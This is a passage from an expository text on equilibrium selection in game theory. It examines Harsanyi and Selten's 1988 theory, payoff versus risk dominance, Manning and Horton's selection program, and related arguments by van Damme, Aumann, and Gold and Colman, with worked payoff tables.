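|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: exit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Both exit" is a strict equilibrium and so a primitive formation. Heads and tails for both players make up another formation, because a player who expects the other to choose heads or tails can get at least 1.5 on average by choosing one of them, and gets 0 by exiting. This formation is also primitive, because no smaller set within it is closed under best replies. If player 1 plays heads, player 2 wants tails, player 1 then wants tails too, and player 2 then wants heads.

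The theory uses the tracing procedure to find one candidate in each primitive formation. Here the candidates are "both exit", which gives each player 1, and an even mixture of heads and tails, which gives each player 1.5. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads and tails with probability 1/5 each and exits with probability 3/5. It belongs to neither primitive formation, so the theory never compares it with the others. The theory also excludes the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt in this way, leaving only "both play risky" and "both play safe" for the payoff comparison.

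When a game has many equilibria, this step can eliminate most of them. Two different primitive formations of a two-player game cannot share an action. If they shared one of player 1's actions, player 2's best replies to it would have to belong to both, and the overlap would be a smaller formation. A two-player game therefore has no more primitive formations than either player has actions. The game in Manning and Horton's sample with 10,051 symmetric equilibria can yield at most one initial candidate per number a player can pick. Manning and Horton's program instead reduces the list by grouping the equilibria into connected components.

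A game with only one primitive formation has only one candidate, which is the solution. Mitzkewitz found that his signalling games, once simplified, have at most two primitive formations, and that if there are two, both are strict equilibria. The comparisons by payoff and risk therefore matter only in those of his games with two strict equilibria.

### When duplicated actions change the solution

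Every listed action has the same probability of occurring by mistake, so the solution can depend on how an analyst lists the actions. In an example from van Damme's survey, player 1 can opt out, enter and play left, or enter and play right. Player 2 plays left or right.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Enter and play left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Enter and play right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

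Player 1 always opts out, since entering yields at most 1. Player 2's choice therefore matters only if player 1 enters by mistake, in which case player 2 wants to avoid a match. The two ways of entering by mistake are equally likely, so player 2 is indifferent between left and right, and the theory assigns each a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose that the analyst lists "enter and play left" twice. Player 1 has the same options as before, but now enters and plays left by mistake with probability 2ε, and enters and plays right by mistake with probability ε. Player 2 should therefore play right. Duplicating "enter and play right" instead makes player 2 play left. The procedure merges equivalent actions only after the duplicate has changed the mistake probabilities, so merging doesn't prevent this.

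In van Damme's example, player 1 opts out and gets 2 in all three cases, but a small change to the payoffs makes the duplicate matter. Suppose that opting out gives player 1 a payoff of 2 if player 2 plays left and 4 if player 2 plays right, and that all other payoffs stay the same. Player 1 still always opts out. With the original list of actions, player 1's expected payoff is 3. Duplicating one of the two ways of entering changes it to 4 or 2, depending on which one is duplicated.

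The standard form avoids the problem if entering and choosing a side are separate moves. Player 1's second agent and player 2 then form a cell and play a separate matching game. Listing "left" twice does not change that game's solution, because the second agent can play each copy less often and still choose each side half the time. The problem remains when player 1 makes a single choice from the whole list. An analyst could delete exact duplicates before adding the mistakes, but would also have to delete actions that duplicate a mixture, since they shift the mistake probabilities too. The analyst must then judge from the situation which actions count as separate mistakes, although a theory based only on the game's structure was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

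### A game that the mistakes decide

Van Damme's 1990 paper contains a more serious example, in which the mistakes change the outcome even though there are no duplicates. Two players each choose A, B or C in a symmetric game.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| C | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Repeated elimination of dominated actions leaves only C, which gives each player 1. B dominates A because both yield 3 against A and 0 against C, but B yields 2 against B while A yields 0. Once A is eliminated, C dominates B because both yield 2 against B, but C yields 1 against C while B yields 0. Every order of elimination gives the same result.

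The original game has four equilibria. In three of them both players choose the same action (A, B or C), and in the fourth each plays A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4. Only the equilibrium in which both play C is strict. The next table gives a player's own payoffs in the perturbed game, omitting terms with ε².

| Intended action | Other intends A | Other intends B | Other intends C |
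|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − 9ε | 7ε | 4ε |
| B | 3 − 7ε | 2 − 3ε | 6ε |
| C | 9ε | 2 − 5ε | 1 − 2ε |

For example, suppose both players intend to play B. They both do so with probability of about 1 − 4ε, which contributes 2 − 8ε to a player's expected payoff. If that player plays C by mistake, the payoff is 2, which adds 2ε. If the other player plays A by mistake, the payoff is 3, which adds 3ε. The other mistakes yield nothing, so the expected payoff is 2 − 3ε.

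B is now strictly better than A in every column, so the theory removes A. But C no longer dominates B, because against a player who intends B, B yields 2 − 3ε and C yields 2 − 5ε. "Both play B" is now a strict equilibrium, and the two candidates are "both play B" and "both play C". Both players get more when they play B, so the theory selects "both play B" by payoff dominance. As ε goes to zero, the solution is "both play B", with a payoff of 2 each.

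B was a candidate in this game only because of the perturbation, even though the payoff comparison appears to make the decision. If the theory had used the strict equilibria of the original game, "both play C" would have been the only candidate.

Giving up payoff dominance would remove the conflict with repeated elimination in this game, where risk dominance favours C, but not in every game. Van Damme also constructed a game with four actions in which payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour a different outcome from repeated elimination. A player's own payoffs in that game are as follows.

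| | Other plays D | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Elimination removes D, then A, then B, and leaves C. But in the perturbed game, the small chance that the other player plays D by mistake makes A slightly better than B against a player who intends A. The only strict equilibria are then "both play A" and "both play C". A player choosing between A and C should choose A if they think the other will play A with probability above about 1/4. A is therefore less risky than C, and it also gives a higher payoff.

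### The case for and against the mistakes

The objection to these results is that they depend on actions that no rational player would choose. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that if players never use dominated actions, and everyone knows this, deleting those actions should not affect which equilibria are self-enforcing. In the three-action game, B is better than C only because the other player might play A by mistake.

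However, repeated elimination can undo the reason for its earlier steps. A is worse than B only against an opponent who plays B, so once B is also removed, the reason for removing A no longer applies. Van Damme also cites a result by Dekel and Fudenberg that players with even slight doubts about each other's payoffs can justify only one round of removing weakly dominated actions, after which they can remove only strictly dominated ones. In the three-action game, this removes A but leaves both B and C, because C only ties with B against an opponent who plays B.

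A stronger objection is to the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely. Suppose the other player intends B but plays A by mistake with probability a and C with probability c. Against A, B yields 3 more than C, and against C it yields 1 less. B is the better choice only if 3a is greater than c, which easily holds when the two mistakes are equally likely. But a player who expects the other to play B loses 2 by playing A by mistake and almost nothing by playing C. If people take more care to avoid more harmful mistakes, A could be much rarer than C, and C would be the better choice. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium requires more harmful mistakes to be far less likely than less harmful ones, and van Damme notes that "both play C" is the only proper equilibrium of this game. The choice between B and C thus depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes, for which the game's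 payoffs alone provide no evidence.

The 1988 theory perturbs games anyway because this guarantees a perfect equilibrium. In a two-player game in normal form, such an equilibrium never uses a dominated action, so the solution always survives the first round of elimination. Van Damme's later survey cites the 1990 paper for the claim that the solution can use dominated strategies, but the examples do not show this. In the three-action game, B becomes dominated only after A is removed. The examples also do not apply to most sequential games. If players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and face no ties, the theory solves the game backwards in standard form and reaches the usual result.

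A procedure that doesn't allow for players' mistakes lacks this protection, as the four-stage version shows in the three-action game. Manning and Horton's program starts from all the equilibria of the original game, including "both play A". That equilibrium gives each player 3, more than any other equilibrium, so the payoff filter would keep it and discard the rest, even though B dominates A. The four-stage version would therefore select A, while the 1988 theory selects B and repeated elimination leaves C.

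## Removing equilibria that are worse for every player

The four-stage version starts with all the game's equilibria. Its first two steps group them and delete every group that is worse for both players than some other group. The 1988 theory also compares payoffs, but only after preparatory steps have left far fewer candidates. Harsanyi and Selten gave this comparison priority over risk, a decision that other game theorists criticized and Harsanyi eventually reversed.

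### Grouping equilibria into components

Two equilibria are adjacent if they differ in exactly one player's strategy. A component consists of an equilibrium and all the others that can be reached from it by moving between adjacent equilibria.

Adjacent equilibria occur only in games with ties. Suppose player 1 uses strategy s in two equilibria, while player 2 uses t in one and t′ in the other. Both t and t′ are best replies to s, so every mixture of them is too. Likewise, s is a best reply to both t and t′, and therefore to every mixture. Pairing s with any of these mixtures gives another equilibrium, so the game has infinitely many, which can happen only if some payoffs tie. Without such ties, every component is a single equilibrium and the first step changes nothing.

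An entry game has both kinds of component. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether to accommodate it or fight. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stay out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

"Enter and accommodate" is a strict equilibrium and forms a component by itself. Staying out is also a best response for the entrant if the incumbent would fight with probability f of at least 1/2, because entering then yields 2(1 − f), which is no more than the 1 it gets by staying out. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 3 whatever it planned to do, so every such f gives an equilibrium. These equilibria differ only in the incumbent's strategy and form the second component.

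Some games have only one equilibrium, and so only one component, which leaves nothing to group or select. In one game from Manning and Horton's paper, each player picks a whole number from 7 to 22 and earns that number plus one. Both earn a bonus of 2 if their numbers differ by more than 4. Picking 22 is always best, so the only equilibrium is for both players to pick 22. If the other player picks 17 or less, 22 earns both the highest basic payoff and the bonus. If the other player picks 18 or more, 22 earns 23, while a number low enough to earn the bonus is at most 17 and earns at most 20.

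### Scoring and deleting components

The second step gives each component C two scores, one for each player:

v(C) = (lowest payoff to player 1 in C, lowest payoff to player 2 in C).

This step deletes a component if another component has a strictly higher score for both players. At least one component always survives, because a component with the highest score for player 1 cannot be deleted.

In the entry game, the scores are (2, 2) for entry and (1, 3) for staying out. The entrant prefers the first and the incumbent prefers the second, so the rule deletes neither. The 1988 theory selects entry without this comparison. In its perturbed game, the entrant enters by mistake with a small probability, so planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected score. Fighting is therefore an inferior action, and once the theory removes it, the entrant enters.

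Manning and Horton's program accepts only symmetric games, but a coin toss that assigns the two roles would make the entry game symmetric. Each player then needs a plan for both roles. If both plan to enter as entrant and accommodate as incumbent, each expects 2. If both plan to stay out as entrant and fight as incumbent, each expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the filter keeps both outcomes. If an unchallenged incumbent earns 4 instead of 3, the equilibria that rest on the threat to fight are worth 2.5 to each player, and the filter deletes the outcome with entry, which the 1988 theory would select. The remaining equilibria depend on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. Because there are many of them, the program would then go on to tracing.

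Scoring a component by its lowest payoffs can also eliminate good outcomes. When one player moves between two adjacent equilibria, that player's payoff stays the same, but the other player's may change. Suppose two colleagues each choose between a joint project, doing the other a favour, and doing nothing. Each gets 1 if both choose the project. Doing a favour takes nothing from the colleague who does it and gives the other 5, unless the other has chosen the project. The table gives a player's own payoffs.

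| | Other does a favour | Other does nothing | Other chooses the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a favour | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the project | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every combination of favours and doing nothing is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing alone. These equilibria belong to one component, which includes "both do a favour", worth 5 to each player, and "both do nothing", worth 0. The component's score is (0, 0), while "both choose the project" is a strict equilibrium with a score of (1, 1). The filter therefore deletes the whole component, including the best outcome.

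The 1988 theory instead merges doing a favour and doing nothing into their even mixture, because a player has no preference between the two. If both colleagues use the mixture, each receives a favour half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.5. This is more than each would get from the project, and the theory selects the mixture.

### Why symmetric equilibria are easy to rank

In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same strategy and face the same situation, so they get the same payoff. If two symmetric equilibria have different payoffs, both players are better off in the one with the higher payoff, so it dominates the other.

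The same is true of components that contain a symmetric equilibrium. Swapping the players leaves such a component unchanged, so both players have the same lowest payoff in it. The filter can therefore rank these components by that payoff and delete all but the highest. More than one can survive only if they tie for the highest.

In the stag hunt, the three equilibria give each player payoffs of 4, 8/3 and 2. The filter keeps only the one with payoff 4, "both play risky", so there are no other equilibria left to compare it with by risk.

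Comparing payoffs removes far fewer equilibria when the players' interests conflict. If two players must agree on how to divide a dollar, no division is better for both than another. Van Damme lists bargaining games of this kind, where the choice between efficient agreements depends on risk, among the first applications of the 1988 theory. He also mentions his work with Werner Güth on Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers may study to show employers that they are productive. The theory selects an equilibrium in that model without using payoff dominance.

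The filter's strength in Manning and Horton's sample therefore comes partly from the type of game they chose. We shouldn't expect the payoff comparison to be as decisive in bargaining or in markets where firms have different roles.

### The safeguard for symmetric equilibria

The filter causes trouble when an asymmetric equilibrium is better for both players than any symmetric one. In the battle of the sexes, each pure equilibrium gives both players more than the mixed one does. The filter therefore deletes the mixed equilibrium, the only symmetric one, even though the players have no way to decide who should get the higher payoff.

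Manning and Horton noticed this problem. In the appendix describing their program, they say that it departs from the 1988 theory by protecting symmetric components from the filter, and the heading of the second step includes the words "symmetry safeguard". But the rule printed under that heading deletes any component that is worse for both players than another, with no exception for symmetric components.

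The announced safeguard could mean that the filter never removes a symmetric component, or that only another symmetric component can remove one. These two readings and the printed rule have different consequences.

| Rule | Stag hunt | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | The filter selects "both play risky" | The filter deletes the mixed equilibrium, and tracing later recovers it |
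| Symmetric components always survive | All three equilibria survive, and list order decides between the two pure ones | The mixed equilibrium survives, and the symmetry filter selects it |
| Only symmetric components can delete symmetric ones | The filter selects "both play risky" | The mixed equilibrium survives, and the symmetry filter selects it |

In the second row, the program could select either the equilibrium with a payoff of 4 or the one with a payoff of 2, depending on the order in which they are listed. The program's risk measure, as printed, is zero for every pure symmetric equilibrium, so the two always tie.

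Complete protection would also make the filter pointless, because the final selection would be the same without the payoff comparison. The filter could delete only components without a symmetric equilibrium, and the third step discards those anyway. Every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, so the program would always have one left to choose.

In the battle of the sexes, the three rules select the same equilibrium through different steps, but in other games they can select different equilibria. Suppose two people can each do job A, B or C. They get 4 each if one does A and the other does B, and 3 each if both do C. Otherwise they get nothing.

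| | Other does A | Other does B | Other does C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both players do best when one does A and the other does B, but nothing in the game determines who should do which. If each chooses between A and B at random, they succeed half the time and get 2 each on average. If both do C, each gets 3 for certain.

The printed rule nevertheless deletes "both do C", because the two ways of splitting A and B give each player 4. No symmetric component survives, so the program uses tracing, starting from the belief that the other player is equally likely to choose any job. Under that belief, the expected payoff is 4/3 from A or B and 1 from C. Tracing leads both players to mix A and B evenly, for an expected payoff of 2. With either version of the safeguard, "both do C" survives and the program selects it.

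The 1988 theory also selects "both do C", but by a longer route. Its payoff comparison first removes that equilibrium, leaving the two ways of splitting A and B. Neither is better for both players or less risky, so the theory replaces the pair with the result of tracing from their even mixture, which is worth 2. It then restores "both do C", the candidate eliminated in the previous round, which wins the new comparison. A single pass through a payoff filter does not reconsider the equilibria it removes, but the safeguard makes up for that here.

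Another part of the appendix suggests that the program may use the printed rule. It includes an instruction to take the first surviving asymmetric component and trace if no symmetric one remains after the third step. With either version of the safeguard, a symmetric component always remains if the list contains a symmetric equilibrium. The instruction could still be a precaution against an incomplete list.

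It is unclear how many of the program's selections come from payoffs and how many come from symmetry or list order. Comparing the program's code with the appendix would settle the question. Manning and Horton wrote that the code "is or will soon be available" on Manning's website. Horton's page for their paper, which is under revision for the journal *Econometrica*, links to two copies of the text but not to any code.

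### Payoff dominance in the 1988 theory

The 1988 theory compares candidate equilibria in pairs. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it, and it then dominates the other however risky it is. Risk matters only when neither equilibrium is better for every player. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) note in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* that payoff dominance has absolute priority in games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria.

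The stag hunt is such a game, so the theory selects "both play risky", although the risk comparison favours playing safe.

Harsanyi and Selten justified preferring an equilibrium that is better for every player by appealing to collective rationality. If one equilibrium is better for both players, each can see this and knows that the other can too, so rational players should expect each other to choose it. In Gold and Colman's explanation of the argument, in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018), risk matters only to players who are uncertain what the others will do, and an equilibrium that is best for everyone removes that uncertainty.

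This reasoning is circular for a player who maximizes only their own payoff. Gold and Colman show this with the Hi-Lo game, in which two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing otherwise. Choosing high is rational for a player who expects the other to choose high, but the other has a reason to choose high only if they expect the first player to do so. The higher payoff doesn't remove the circularity, because a player who expects the other to choose low still does better by choosing low.

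Gold and Colman reject one argument for choosing high, which treats the other player's choice as unknown and gives each action a probability of 1/2. High is then worth 1 on average and low is worth 1/2. They reject the argument because it contradicts itself. If it were valid, the other player would use it too and choose high for certain, so the probability of 1/2 would be wrong. Yet it seems obvious that people should choose high, and Gold and Colman report that nearly everyone in experiments does.

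Payoff dominance also makes the selection depend on payoffs that don't affect individual incentives. Van Damme points out that the 1988 theory can select different equilibria in games with the same best replies. In a stag hunt, for example, adding 3 to each player's payoff whenever the other player plays safe leaves best replies unchanged but can change which equilibrium the theory selects.

| | Other plays risky | Other plays safe |
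|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4 | 3 |
| Safe | 3 | 5 |

The bonus depends only on what the other player does, so it gives no one a reason to change their own action. Playing risky is still better exactly when the other player plays risky with probability above 2/3. But "both play safe" now gives each player 5 and "both play risky" gives each 4, so payoff dominance favours playing safe. Only someone who considers what is best for both players, rather than just their own best reply, would have a reason to treat the two games differently.

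### Whether talking can create trust

Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) challenged the idea that players could solve the stag hunt by agreeing beforehand to play risky. The argument for this idea is that both playing risky is an equilibrium, so neither player would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it.

Suppose player 1 intends to play safe in the original stag hunt. Player 1 then gets 3 if player 2 plays risky and 2 if player 2 plays safe, so player 1 wants player 2 to play risky and has a reason to promise to play risky too. A player 1 who really intends to play risky has the same reason to make that promise. Player 2 therefore learns nothing from the promise, and if player 2 was too doubtful to play risky before hearing it, player 2 will still be too doubtful afterwards.

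The argument depends on the payoff from playing safe varying with what the other player does. If playing safe always gave a payoff of 2, a player who intended to play safe would gain nothing by lying, so a promise to play risky could be informative.

Aumann's argument also assumes that players decide what to do before they decide what to say. Clark and colleagues report that Joseph Farrell found the argument compelling under that assumption, but much less clear if players talk first and choose afterwards. A player who has promised to play risky and expects to be believed should keep the promise, since the other player will then play risky too. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they still expected talk to help a good deal in the stag hunt.

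Clark and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 160 people at the University of Manchester. They used two stag hunts with slightly different payoffs. In the first, the safe action gave the same payoff whatever the other player did, so Aumann's argument did not apply. In the second, each player was always better off if the other chose the risky action. Every participant played one of the games for ten rounds, with a new opponent each time. In half the sessions, both players announced their intended action before choosing, but they were free to choose differently.

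| Game | Announcements | Both played risky | Players chose different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action always pays the same | No | 2% | 30% |
| Safe action always pays the same | Yes | 70% | 13.5% |
| Each always wants the other to play risky | No | 5.5% | 27% |
| Each always wants the other to play risky | Yes | 18.5% | 47% |

Players made similar announcements in both games. From the fourth round on, 88% of the announcements were promises to make the risky choice. When both players had promised this, they kept their word in more than 96% of choices in the first game, but in less than half in the second.

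These results support Aumann's explanation of why promises fail, but not the stronger claim that talk has no effect. Announcements increased risky play in the second game by a statistically significant amount. They also increased the share of pairs who chose different actions, because some people believed promises that their opponents then broke. Participants could have learned to distrust promises over the ten rounds, so the experiment does not show that people would distrust them in a single meeting, the situation the 1988 theory addresses.

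In the postscript to their book, Harsanyi and Selten agreed with Aumann that free communication might not help the players reach the better equilibrium. They wrote that players could be expected to reach it only if payoff dominance "is part of the rationality concept they are using" from the start. Anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must therefore include it explicitly in the theory.

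This reply is consistent. If all players accept a theory that recommends playing risky, and know that the others accept it, each can be confident that the others will play risky, and the danger of playing risky alone disappears. But a theory that recommended playing safe would be just as self-enforcing, for the same reason. Common acceptance of a theory explains why players follow its recommendation, but gives no reason to prefer a theory with payoff dominance to one without it. Van Damme concludes that the case for giving payoffs priority is not compelling, and says that Harsanyi and Selten admit this.

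### Reasoning as a team

Gold and Colman offer a different justification for payoff dominance, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what I expect the others to do?" They find the combination of actions that is best for the group and do their part in it. In the stag hunt, "both play risky" is uniquely best for the pair, so if both players reason as a team, and both know it, each will play risky.

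Players who care about each other's payoffs can still end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both. In the Hi-Lo game, both players always get the same amount, so the weight each gives to the other's payoff makes no difference. In the stag hunt, suppose each player values the average of the two payoffs. Both playing risky is then worth 4, both playing safe is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth 1.5. Playing risky is now the better choice if the other player does so with probability above 1/6, instead of the 2/3 required when players value only their own payoffs. But both playing safe remains an equilibrium, so unselfish players still have to choose between the two. Team reasoning resolves this by evaluating the pair's combined actions instead of one player's reply to the other.

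But the 1988 theory cannot simply adopt team reasoning. Gold and Colman also use team reasoning to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the earlier example of two firms that undercut each other's prices. Cooperation is not an equilibrium there, so the 1988 theory can never recommend it. Harsanyi and Selten would have to explain why players think collectively when they choose between equilibria but individually when they decide whether to keep to one. The usual answer is that recommendations must be self-enforcing, but a person who really reasoned as a team member would not need them to be.

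Gold and Colman also doubt that rationality alone can require people to see themselves as part of a team, and suggest that the obligation may be moral. Their account makes choosing the payoff-dominant outcome rational for players who already identify with the group, which is a narrower claim than Harsanyi and Selten needed.

### When two players would abandon the better equilibrium

With more than two players, an equilibrium that is better for everyone can give some of them a reason to deviate together. In an example from van Damme, player 3 moves first and can stop the game, which gives each of the three players a payoff of 1. If player 3 continues, players 1 and 2 choose left or right.

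| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays left | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays right | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, player 3 continues and the others play left, so everyone gets 2. In another, player 3 stops because the others are likely to play right, and everyone gets only 1.

But once player 3 has continued, only players 1 and 2 still have to choose, and both prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2. If it is rational for a group to move to an equilibrium that all its members prefer, these two should switch to right. Player 3 then gets 0 and would have done better to stop. So the principle that favoured the first equilibrium at the start counts against it later in the game. The same problem arises if all three choose simultaneously, since players 1 and 2 could secretly agree to play right.

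The 1988 theory avoids the contradiction by solving smaller parts of a game first. Players 1 and 2 form a cell, for the same reason as the players who choose after entry in the outside-option game. Within the cell, payoff dominance selects "both play right". Player 3 therefore expects 0 from continuing and stops. The theory selects an equilibrium that pays everyone 1, although another pays everyone 2. So payoff dominance has priority over risk only among candidates the theory compares directly, and splitting the game can prevent that comparison. A filter that compared whole equilibria, like the one in the four-stage version, would delete the outcome in which player 3 stops.

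In Aumann's strong equilibrium, no group of players can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members, but many games have no such equilibrium. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a weaker condition, coalition-proofness, which considers a joint deviation only if no smaller group of the deviators would then want to deviate again. In the three-player game, coalition-proofness excludes the equilibrium that pays 2, because switching to right benefits players 1 and 2 and neither would then want to deviate again.

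In a two-player game, the only group with more than one member is the pair, so an equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other equilibrium is better for both players. If every component contains a single equilibrium, the printed payoff filter keeps exactly these equilibria. The three-player objection therefore doesn't affect Manning and Horton's program, but Aumann's objection still does.

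Van Damme thinks that a theory of noncooperative games should not discard equilibria just because they are worse for every player, though he accepts that this tempting shortcut sometimes gives useful insights. Like Nash, he would instead add any chance to talk or make joint plans as a move in the game.

### Harsanyi's theory without payoff comparisons

According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi gave up the payoff-dominance principle in a footnote to the 1995 paper that introduced his new theory, and credited Aumann's argument for the change.

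Van Damme singles out two differences between the 1988 theory and the new one, which selects the most probable equilibrium. The new theory leaves out payoff comparisons between equilibria, and it looks for the least risky of all the equilibria together instead of comparing them in pairs. Either change is possible without the other, so Harsanyi could have given up payoff dominance and kept the older theory's risk comparison. Without payoff dominance, the 1988 theory's remaining criterion would select "both play safe" in the stag hunt, and each player would get 2 instead of 4.

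Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, proposes a broader definition of risk dominance that partly resolves the conflict between the two criteria. Manning and Horton based their program on the 1988 theory, so their benchmark for human play includes a payoff criterion that one of the theory's two creators had abandoned three decades earlier.

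## Comparing two equilibria by risk

When neither of two equilibria is better for every player, the 1988 theory compares them by risk. For games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten give a formula that uses only four numbers. In larger games, they define risk dominance through the tracing procedure.

### Deviation losses and their product

In a game of this size, two strict equilibria always differ in both players' actions. Call the equilibria A and B, and use the same letters for the actions that belong to them. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the amount that the player loses by switching alone to the other action. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two players' deviation losses at A, and b₁ and b₂ their losses at B. All four are positive because the equilibria are strict. A risk-dominates B if

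a₁a₂ > b₁b₂,

and B risk-dominates A if the second product is larger. If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

A large deviation loss makes an equilibrium less risky because it gives the player a strong reason to keep to the equilibrium action even when the other player might not.

In the stag hunt, each player loses 1 by deviating from "both play risky" and 2 by deviating from "both play safe". The products of the two players' losses are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4, so "both play safe" risk-dominates "both play risky". If the payoff from both playing risky rose from 4 to 5, the products would be equal. Above 5, "both play risky" would be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

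Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, give an example in which the risk is easier to feel. You and a stranger each choose whether to accept a bet. If both of you accept, you each win $10,000. If only one of you accepts, that person loses $90,000. Both accepting and both declining are equilibria. Both players do better when they accept, but the deviation loss there is only $10,000, compared with $90,000 when both decline. If money measures utility, the products of the two players' deviation losses are 100 million for accepting and 8.1 billion for declining. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate to accept even after talking to the stranger.

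### How much confidence each equilibrium requires

The product rule can also be stated in terms of beliefs. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will play A with probability q. Compared with playing B, playing A gains a₁ if player 2 plays A and costs b₁ if player 2 plays B. Player 1 therefore prefers A if qa₁ is greater than (1 − q)b₁, which means that q must be greater than

r₁ = b₁ / (a₁ + b₁).

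Player 2 has a similar threshold, r₂ = b₂ / (a₂ + b₂). These thresholds measure how confident each player has to be before playing A. Van Damme adds them up to measure the risk of A, and A risk-dominates B exactly when r₁ + r₂ is less than 1. To see why, write the condition as r₁ < 1 − r₂, or

b₁ / (a₁ + b₁) < a₂ / (a₂ + b₂).

Multiplying out and cancelling the term a₂b₁ on both sides leaves b₁b₂ < a₁a₂, which is the product rule.

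A third version compares areas. Draw a square in which one side shows the probability that player 1 plays A and the other side shows the probability that player 2 does. Each point represents a pair of beliefs. A is the better action for both players in a rectangle with area

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) = a₁a₂ / [(a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)].

B is better for both players in a rectangle with area r₁r₂, which equals b₁b₂ divided by the same denominator. The equilibrium with the larger product therefore has the larger area. In the stag hunt, both thresholds for playing risky are 2/3, so the area is 1/9 for both playing risky and 4/9 for both playing safe. In the remaining 4/9 of the square, one player is confident enough to play risky and the other is not.

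If the game is symmetric and both players use the same action in each equilibrium, the two players' thresholds are equal. A risk-dominates B if this common threshold is below 1/2, so the risk-dominant action is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024) use this best-reply test as a shorthand for risk dominance. In the stag hunt, playing risky against such an opponent yields 2 on average, and playing safe yields 2.5.

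The shorthand fails when the players' interests differ. In the example of standard and normal form, this happens in the two-player game that follows if player 1 continues.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays left | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays right | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

If each player expected the other to play left or right with equal probability, player 1 would play left, player 2 would play right, and both would get nothing. The product rule considers both players at once, giving "both play left" a product of 3 × 1 = 3 and "both play right" a product of 1 × 4 = 4, so "both play right" risk-dominates. Player 1 prefers left only if the probability that player 2 plays left is above 1/4, while player 2 prefers left only if the probability that player 1 plays left is above 4/5. These thresholds add up to 1.05, and a sum above 1 also means that "both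 play right" risk-dominates.

Lahiri overlooks this difference. He attributes to Harsanyi and Selten a test that each player applies separately, and objects that in the battle of the sexes it makes both players insist on the equilibrium they prefer, so their choices do not form an equilibrium. The objection is correct for the separate test but not for the product rule, under which neither pure equilibrium risk-dominates the other because both have a product of 3 × 1 = 3.

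Lahiri's own proposal changes the players' beliefs. The separate test treats every probability with which the other player might choose an action as equally likely, but Lahiri lets a player give more weight to probabilities above 1/2. In a stag hunt with deviation losses of 1 and 2, suppose a player gives the upper half of the range seven times the weight of the lower half. The chance that the other player's probability of playing risky exceeds 2/3 is then 7/12, so playing risky passes the test. The risk comparison now favours the equilibrium with higher payoffs, but only for players who already expect others to lean towards playing risky. Lahiri suggests this expectation could come from knowing the other player's temperament, which the 1988 theory doesn't allow as a source of beliefs.

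### Why the rule multiplies the losses

A sum of deviation losses would depend on the units of each player's payoffs. In the table above, the sums are 4 for "both play left" and 5 for "both play right". If player 1's payoffs were written in units a tenth as large, the sums would become 31 and 14, reversing the ranking. The products would become 30 and 40, which keeps their order.

The product also connects risk dominance to Nash's bargaining solution. Suppose two people can divide $100 either equally or with $80 for the first and $20 for the second, and get nothing unless they name the same division. Each person's deviation loss is then their share. The product is 2,500 for the equal division and 1,600 for the other, so the equal division risk-dominates. Nash's solution also selects the equal division, because it has the larger product of gains. In a passage that van Damme and Carlsson quote,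 Harsanyi and Selten wrote that they had intended this agreement with Nash.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four axioms, because its agreement with Nash could make it look as if they had chosen it to get a particular answer.

1. **Completeness.** In every game of this kind, either A risk-dominates B, or B risk-dominates A, or neither dominates.
2. **Symmetry.** If the game is symmetric and one player prefers A while the other prefers B, neither dominates.
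3. **Best-reply invariance.** If two games have the same best replies, they have the same risk-dominance relation.
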